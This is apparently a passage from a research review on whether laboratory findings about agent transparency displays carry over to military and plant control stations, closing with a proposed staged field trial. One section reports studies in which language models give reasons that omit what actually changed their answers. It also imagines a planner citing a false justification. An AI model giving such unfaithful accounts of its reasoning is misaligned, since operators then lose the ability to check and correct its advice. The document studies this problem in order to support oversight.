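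In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its progress, alerts, past actions and next steps. Operators rated their workload no higher with these displays than without them, but they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often. The researchers would not have found these drawbacks from the workload ratings alone.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. This is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where information appeared. An agent that runs a whole plant gives operators more to follow wherever the information appears. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare showing the same agent's activity on the plant displays with showing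 it on its own screen.

The drawback of a separate screen should be greatest when the operator's other work is visual. A drone operator who looks away from the map to read why the agent chose a route cannot watch the map for new threats. If the agent rejected a road because of fog, a fog symbol on that road could explain the choice without making the operator look away.

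## Whether laboratory findings hold in operational control stations

Most experiments on agent transparency used students who judged one plan at a time in a short simulation. A working control station differs in several ways, and each difference could make a display look more or less useful in the laboratory than it would be on duty.

| | Typical experiment | Working station | Likely bias in the measured benefit |
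|---|---|---|---|
| **Operators** | Students with brief training | Trained crews | Could go either way |
| **Timing** | Separate trials | A continuous mission | Too high for catching errors, too low in some other respects |
| **Other work** | Often none | Radio, camera feeds, other vehicles | Too high |
| **Wrong advice** | A fifth to a third of trials | Rare | Too high |
| **Agent** | Scripted | Real software | Too high |

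Trained operators may need a detailed display less than students do. Someone who has flown one type of aircraft for two years knows its range in a headwind and can reject a route that is too long without seeing a fuel bar. If crews already have to compare every plan with the latest patrol report, a list of the agent's assumptions might speed up the check without helping them catch more errors. But experts may also benefit more from the detail, because they are better at recognising a doubtful assumption and have had time to learn the display. In one Australian experiment, the detailed display improved sensitivity only in the last block of missions, so a test on beginners could miss a benefit that comes with practice.

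In most experiments with separate trials, a new mission appears, the participant judges it, and the simulation resets. Each new mission prompts the participant to look at the display. At a control station, an operator might approve a sound route at 09:00 that becomes dangerous at 09:20, when a patrol reports a roadblock. Nothing prompts the operator to judge the route again, and an explanation shown only with the original proposal does not help. Experiments with separate trials therefore probably overstate how often transparency would help an operator catch an error.

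Laboratory experiments may understate the value of transparency. Participants in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues received feedback after every mission, so they could judge the agent by its record. In the field, an operator who reroutes a convoy may never learn whether the original road was safe, and so depends more on the agent's reasons. Decisions in a continuous mission also affect later ones. For example, sending the only aircraft with a thermal camera to inspect a fishing boat leaves none for an intruder who appears ten minutes later. A projection that showed this consequence would be more useful at a real station than in a simulation that returns every vehicle after each trial.

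The agent's error rate probably matters most to whether these findings hold in operational control stations. In the first IMPACT experiment, the fullest display raised the share of wrong plans that people rejected from 55% to 81%. The agent was wrong 37.5% of the time, so the display would help people catch about ten extra errors in 100 decisions. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time and the display worked just as well, people would catch one extra error in about 385 decisions. If the fuller display took five seconds longer to read, the added reading time for each extra error caught would rise from 51 seconds to 32 minutes. That could still be worthwhile if the error would destroy an aircraft, but the benefit for the time spent would be much smaller than in the experiment.

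A transparency display would probably work less well with an agent that rarely makes errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. A display that made errors conspicuous could counteract this, which would make it more valuable with a reliable agent. The little available evidence doesn't support this possibility, since extra detail did not help people catch the more reliable agent's errors in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues.

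### Trained crews in realistic simulators

Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the whole plant. Whether transparency helped the crews depended on what the automation did. These experiments are among the strongest evidence on its value to professionals.

In the two experiments where transparency helped, the displays showed the workings of small automatic functions, such as interlocks and controllers. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. If a pump won't start because a valve is closed, the operator already wants to know why. Showing the active interlock where the operator is looking lets them know to open the valve. Without that information, they may waste time looking for a fault in the pump.

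The benefits disappeared in the third experiment, when an agent took over whole procedures. Its participants were also licensed crews, so inexperience can't explain the result. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment, probably this one, as evidence that showing operators more information about the automation can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

A nuclear control room is in some ways easier to work in than a military station. Several people share the work, so one can read about the agent while another watches the plant. The plant's layout stays the same from day to day, and nobody is trying to deceive the sensors. A lone drone operator has none of these advantages, so a display that distracted a nuclear crew might distract that operator more. But someone directing drones over unfamiliar terrain may also need the agent's reasons more, because the operator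 can know less beforehand.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces. They are discussing the scale of automation levels, but the same doubt applies to transparency. Skraaning and colleagues consider it premature to treat the SAT model as validated, partly because its tests used different tasks and inconsistent displays. Testing the model on different tasks could have shown that it works widely, but because the displays also varied, a poor result in one experiment might come from the setting or from a badly designed display.

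The experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues on 34 ship navigators also suggests that professionals can benefit from transparency, at least in understanding what an agent is doing. Military aircrew are a closer comparison. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that assists a helicopter crew in missions with uncrewed aircraft. The agent reasons about the situation and the crew's tasks, and adjusts its help to how busy the crew is. Participants answered questions about the situation better when the agent was more transparent.

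The helicopter task is much closer to military work than choosing a vehicle from a pair of graphs, because a crew has to fly, navigate and keep track of other aircraft while dealing with the agent. The better answers therefore suggest that people can take in information about an agent during a demanding mission. They don't show that a crew would stop the agent from carrying out a bad plan. Showing that would require counting the bad plans that crews stopped with and without the display.

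### The full IMPACT station and the allied exercise

The IMPACT experiments on transparency used a cut-down version of the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory also evaluated the fuller control station, in which an operator directs simulated vehicles by calling plays. Behymer, Rothwell and colleagues (2017) compared it with a simpler baseline station in *Initial Evaluation of the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies*, and the results favoured the fuller station.

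This is better evidence for the station than for transparency. The full station combined a planner, a library of plays, and displays for comparing plans. An operator who responded to an intruder faster may have benefited from the planner's speed, even if they ignored every explanation. To isolate the effect of transparency, researchers would have to keep the planner and the plays and remove only the information about how the agent chose its plan.

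This research was part of Autonomous Warrior, an allied exercise held at Jervis Bay, Australia, in November 2018. Operators used a system called Allied IMPACT to direct several uncrewed vehicles with the help of decision aids from the participating countries, including Hou's Canadian tool for engaging targets.

An exercise can expose problems that a simulation leaves out. Radio links drop, vehicles report their positions late, and sunlight on a screen can hide a faded icon. If operators can use a decision aid under these conditions, that is evidence that it is usable in the field. But an exercise usually has no comparison group, and operators' favourable opinions are weak evidence that a display helps them catch errors. In the second IMPACT experiment, for example, participants made their best decisions with the display they found least usable.

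Experience in service could also provide evidence, but *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* points out that the literature lacks accounts of how real crews fared with automation designed around different ideas of transparency. The Boeing accidents are an exception, though they show the harm from hiding a function that later failed rather than the benefit of any particular explanation.

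A useful indication can also be lost before a design reaches the cockpit. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing considered a light that would warn pilots if MCAS failed, then merged it with the failure indicator for another system. Company minutes recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training. A military programme could face similar pressure if a display that tested well in the laboratory needed an extra week of training or a larger screen. To find out whether an experimental result will carry over, researchers therefore need to test the display that operators will actually receive, including any changes made to fit the budget and schedule.

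### What the directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

For both kinds, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators so that they can make informed decisions about engaging targets. The Department of Defense suggests clearly indicating actions as one way to achieve this. The directive also calls for technology and data that are transparent to the relevant staff and that they can audit and explain. The version it replaced, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

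These requirements leave a designer a lot of freedom. A screen that displays "Drone 2 will attack the vehicle at the crossroads. Press to approve" could be readily understandable without giving a reason, a projection or any indication of uncertainty, so Level 1 of the SAT model might be enough. The wording on explanation is stronger, but "explainable by relevant personnel" means that somebody must be able to explain the technology, and that person could be an engineer at a depot rather than the operator who has 15 seconds to decide.

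A more precise rule could specify who needs which information. Skraaning and colleagues describe an IEEE standard, then in preparation, that would set separate measurable levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the public. An investigator might need the complete log of a planner's calculations, which would be useless to an operator under fire. If a directive specified the operator and the time available to read the display, testers could check whether people understood it in that time.

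The policy may soon change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen in early September. No revised text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 requirements are the latest public ones.

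Just Security raises a case that is also a transparency problem. In this case, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. For the operator to judge, the display would have to show that the original group no longer exists and why the software classified a particular tank as part of it. A label that reads only "approved target group" would not show that the formation had scattered.

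The other case concerns agents that advise commanders before anyone aims a weapon. Scale AI describes agents that would combine incoming data and propose courses of action, and Just Security notes that it is uncertain how the directive's definitions apply to them. Much of the transparency research is about agents of this kind, such as RoboLeader, which recommended routes but did not fire weapons. If the interface rules apply only to the weapon, a misleading display could influence the plan several steps before the weapon is used without breaking the rules.

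### Newer robots and drones

Public descriptions of newer drones give more detail about who decides whether to attack than about what that person sees. Anduril, a US defence company, markets teams of low-cost autonomous vehicles under one operator. Its Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. According to a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the drone could carry out the whole mission, but the operator must still decide whether to attack each potential target.

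That arrangement puts the operator in much the same position as participants in the IMPACT experiments, except that the decision concerns an attack. The description leaves out details that determine whether the approval is a real check. The operator might see only a video image with a box around a truck, or might also see the features that made the software classify it as military and a list of similar objects it has confused in the past, and would be "in the loop" in either case.

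The squad robot experiments still appear to be the most direct published tests of transparency for Army formations that mix soldiers with ground robots, but they used simulated robots that participants could not command. A more recent Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues tested 24 trained aviators, but they performed general flying tasks and had no robots or drones to direct. Neither line of work shows whether a soldier can catch a robot formation's mistakes from its control screen.

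There are also doubts about how closely the armed forces check new systems in general. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

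The same office looked at a fast route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent testing office had only 15 of about 110 such programmes on its oversight list. The programmes include many weapons with no autonomous functions, and the services can run their own tests. But the low coverage matters because independent testers are best placed to insist on a comparison with a simpler display.

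The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute in New York, says that many claims about the effectiveness of experimental military drones remain untested, and that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently. If a display is meant to support that check, the test should measure how often operators notice that a target is false before approving it. A demonstration in which the software identifies every target correctly can't measure this, because operators have no false targets to notice.

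### When the agent's reasons may not be its own

In the laboratory, the reasons on the screen were accurate because the experimenters set both the agent's recommendations and the reasons for them. Wright and colleagues decided that RoboLeader would recommend a detour and that the reason would be dense fog, so the software had no separate reasoning that the message could misreport. In an agent with explicit rules, a programmer can also ensure that the displayed reason is accurate by showing the rule the agent applied.

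A learned model works differently because nobody writes down the rule for a particular output. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good enough. Suppose a route planner was trained on old missions in which commanders avoided the northern road because of a minefield. The mines are now gone, but the planner still avoids the road. When an operator asks why, a language model attached to the planner generates the answer "Dense fog ahead" from current data showing fog in the north. The fog is real, but it isn't why the planner avoided the road.

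Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested the faithfulness of the reasoning that two language models write out before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

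A military planning model could easily receive a similar hint. If a commander's message suggests a preference for the coastal route, the model might choose that route for this reason but cite fuel consumption as the justification. The operator would check the fuel figures, find them correct, and approve a plan that merely repeated the commander's preference.

The experiment used artificial hints and two models that are now old, so its percentages don't apply to a current planning aid. But its main result, that a model can write a fluent explanation that leaves out something that changed its answer, needs only a few clear cases to support it. Readers can't detect such an omission from the text alone.

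Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also found a mismatch between a model's explanation and its actual method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from human writing but had learned to do addition in a different way, so its explanation could be wrong without any intention to deceive.

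If the display showed reasons other than the ones behind the agent's advice, it would weaken the error-catching method that worked best in the experiments. In IMPACT and the convoy studies, operators could compare the agent's reason with a message the agent hadn't received. Suppose the agent gives wrong advice in 100 cases, and in each one the operator has information that contradicts the agent's actual reason. When the display always shows that reason, the operator spots the conflict in 80 cases. If it shows the actual reason in only 40 cases, and a different but true reason in the other 60, the operator will spot about 32.

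Unfaithful reasons can also make people reject good advice. The planner might avoid the northern road because a bridge is too weak, but give fog as its reason. An operator who knows the fog has cleared would then overrule the planner and send a heavy vehicle over the bridge. A scripted experiment can't reveal either problem unless the researchers put false reasons in the script.

Skraaning and colleagues suggest that operators might understand future automation fully, not at all because it runs invisibly, or through a simplified rationale for the decisions of an otherwise opaque system. They call the last of these "attainable comprehension" and think it may be the one to develop for smart automation. It is a practical aim, but the rationale has to keep the factors that contributed most to the decision. Citing only fog, for example, would be a bad simplification if fog contributed nothing.

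Engineers can partly check a planner's stated reason by changing the input. If the stated reason for avoiding the northern road is fog, they can remove the fog from the data and run the planner again. If it now recommends the road, the fog mattered. If it still avoids the road, the stated reason becomes doubtful, though fog and another factor, such as a weak bridge, may each have been enough to rule the road out. Removing each factor alone and then both together would distinguish these cases. The check covers only factors that engineers think to remove, so it could miss the planner's old tendency to avoid mines.

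Some information on a display is easier to verify than the agent's reasons. Operators can compare a predicted arrival time with the actual one, and a separate program can calculate from fuel and distance whether a drone can return. A designer who doubts a learned planner's explanations could show its proposed action and an independently calculated outcome, and leave out the reasons until they pass a test. This display would use SAT Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2, a combination the main SAT experiments did not try.

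### A trial that would test transfer

A field trial that compared two displays could show whether the better one helps there. It could not show whether the laboratory result had carried over, because a different outcome might come from the people, the setting or the agent. To find out, researchers would have to use the same two displays throughout and change the conditions in stages:

| Stage | Conditions |
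|---|---|
| **1** | Students judge separate plans from a scripted agent that is wrong 25% of the time |
| **2** | Trained operators replace the students |
| **3** | The plans arrive during a continuous simulated mission, with camera feeds and radio traffic |
| **4** | Only 5% of the plans are wrong |
| **5** | The planning software intended for service replaces the scripted agent |
| **6** | Real vehicles replace simulated ones during an exercise |

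If the fuller display helped at stage 3 but not at stage 4, the likely cause would be the rarity of errors. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a comparable programme at its Human Performance Test Facility. The programme collects data from novices and people with operational experience and tries to balance realism with laboratory control.

One display would show the agent's proposed action, the vehicles and the map, as the station would without added explanation. The other would add reasons, projections and known gaps in the agent's information. From stage 2, the same operators would use both displays on different days, with half starting on each. Everyone would practise until their speed stopped improving, so that a display wouldn't score badly just because it was unfamiliar.

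The number of wrong plans limits what the trial can detect. Suppose operators catch 60% of wrong plans with the simple display and 80% with the fuller one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 80 wrong plans per display. If an operator judges 40 plans in a shift and two are wrong, that takes about 40 shifts with each display. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, it would take about 200 shifts with each.

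Comparing the benefit between stages takes even more data. If the benefit is 20 percentage points at one stage and zero at the next, researchers need about 170 wrong plans per display at each stage to have the same chance of detecting the change. Thirty operators who each work three shifts with each display would supply 180. To detect a fall from 20 points to 10, researchers would need more than 650. A trial of realistic size could therefore show whether a large benefit disappears in the field, but probably not whether it halves. These sample sizes assume that decisions are independent. They are too low because decisions by the same operator tend to be alike, but comparing each operator's results on the two displays would partly offset this.

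From stage 5, researchers should cause the errors by changing what the software receives. They could withhold a patrol report, corrupt a fuel reading, or supply an outdated map. The planner would then make and explain its own mistake. Operators would have a fair chance of catching a mistake caused by a withheld report, because they could check other messages, but not one caused by a corrupted fuel reading that appears on every screen. The corrupted reading would test whether the fuller display makes people more confident in a bad plan. Including several kinds of error would avoid the bias in IMPACT, where every wrong plan had the same kind of cause.

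Tests with real vehicles can use simulated dangers. The wrong route would lead into a minefield that exists only on the map, and a safety officer with a list of the planted errors would stop the vehicle at the edge of the minefield. Operators would know that the agent could be wrong, but not how often or when.

The main result would be the share of wrong plans that operators stopped before the vehicle reached the danger. Researchers would also count the right plans that operators refused, the figures they missed on the camera feeds, and the approvals that came too late. They should decide beforehand how many missed figures would outweigh catching one more wrong plan, because a display can improve route decisions by taking attention from other tasks. Eye tracking could show whether operators read the displayed reasons.

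Before stage 5, engineers would run the planner on several hundred test cases, then rerun each case without the factor the planner gave as its reason. The share of recommendations that changed would give a rough measure of how far operators could use those reasons. If a display helped with the scripted agent but not with the real planner, this share would help researchers tell whether operators had failed to use the reasons or the reasons had been poor.

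Operators should take the same test again after three months of using the station, with a few errors planted among their ordinary work. By then they will have read hundreds of sound explanations, and some operators may have stopped reading them.
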